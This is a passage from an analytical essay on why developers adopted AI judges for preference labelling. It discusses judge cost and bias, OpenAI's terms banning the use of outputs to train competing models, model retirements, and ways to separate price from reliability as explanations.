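Low prices let a developer reduce random error by buying more labels, but correcting a judge's consistent errors requires a more reliable judge, a better prompt or some human labels. The value of a better judge depended on which judge it replaced. With the same prompt, GPT-4's bias was eight percentage points lower than ChatGPT's but only one point lower than Claude's, and GPT-4 cost almost four times as much as Claude.

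### OpenAI's ban on building competitors

OpenAI's terms of use worked against adoption. In the version of 14 March 2023, the day it released GPT-4, OpenAI (2023) forbade customers to "use output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI". A judge's verdict is also output, so the ban can apply to preference labels as well as to example responses. The Alpaca team cited OpenAI's terms, LLaMA's licence and the lack of adequate safety measures as its reasons for prohibiting commercial use of its model.

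OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023), updated on 28 August, kept the ban but allowed customers to train models that mainly classify or organize data, as long as they did not distribute or sell those models. A reward model that a company keeps to itself might qualify, since it sorts responses into better and worse, but the chat model the company then trains using its scores might not. The exception helps even less with DPO, which trains the chat model directly on the labels.

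The ban has changed little since. OpenAI's consumer terms that took effect on 1 January 2026 still prohibit using output to develop competing models, as do its *Europe Terms of Use*. A later OpenAI agreement for business customers contains the same ban "except for a Permitted Exception".

OpenAI's terms probably deterred companies more than universities, since it is debatable whether a free research model competes with OpenAI. Adoption patterns are consistent with this. Google and Anthropic used their own judges, and the group based mainly at NAVER wanted to avoid depending on proprietary models, while a university group labelled UltraFeedback with GPT-4. But Google and Anthropic would have had little reason to pay for a competitor's model anyway. Published datasets may also have weakened the ban in practice, because someone who only downloads GPT-4's labels may never have accepted the terms.

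Groups that paid to use another company's model as a judge also risked losing access to it. In July 2023 OpenAI announced that it would retire text-davinci-003 on 4 January 2024. Four of the 13 simulated annotators in AlpacaFarm used that model, so after that date nobody could run the original pool unchanged. Labels that a group had already collected remained usable, which is another advantage of a ready-made dataset.

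### What could separate price from reliability

GPT-4 made judges more reliable, and any paying developer could soon use it, so either reliability or access could explain a rise in AI labelling after its release. The published evidence of its reliability doesn't help to separate the two, because Zheng and colleagues posted their agreement figures in June 2023 and OpenAI opened the GPT-4 API to paying developers in July. UltraFeedback came out in October, and its developers could have been responding to either.

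The months when GPT-4 had a waitlist are more informative, because some groups had access and others had only cheaper judges. If reliability was decisive, groups without access should have kept using human labels or waited. If price was decisive, they should have labelled their data with ChatGPT, which anyone could use from March. To compare these explanations, a researcher would need to know when each group got access and account for OpenAI not handing out invitations at random. Groups already working on alignment could apply for subsidized access, and they were also the most likely to want preference labels.

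Later price cuts offer another test of whether price kept groups from using AI labels, because the cheaper judges were almost as reliable. In *AlpacaEval*'s table, GPT-4 costs $13.60 per 1,000 labels and agrees with the crowd 69.2% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo costs $5.50 and agrees 68.1% of the time, while Llama 3, an open model from Meta, costs $0.40 and agrees 67.5% of the time. If many groups switched from human to AI labels only after these cheaper judges appeared, price must have been holding them back. If few did, the groups still using human labels probably had other reasons, such as doubts about quality.

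DPO is a simpler training method, so it makes every preference dataset more useful, whoever labelled it. If DPO was the main reason AI labels spread, downloads of the human datasets from OpenAI and Anthropic should have risen along with those of UltraFeedback. If researchers took up DPO but mostly ignored the human datasets, something about the AI labels attracted them, perhaps their quality or the wider range of instructions.

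A count of public preference datasets by month and labeller would be the most useful evidence. A jump in spring 2023, mostly in datasets labelled by ChatGPT, would support price and access as the explanation. If the jump came after July and consisted of GPT-4 labels, it would fit both that explanation and the strength of the judge. Telling them apart would then require records of which other judges the researchers had tried and rejected.
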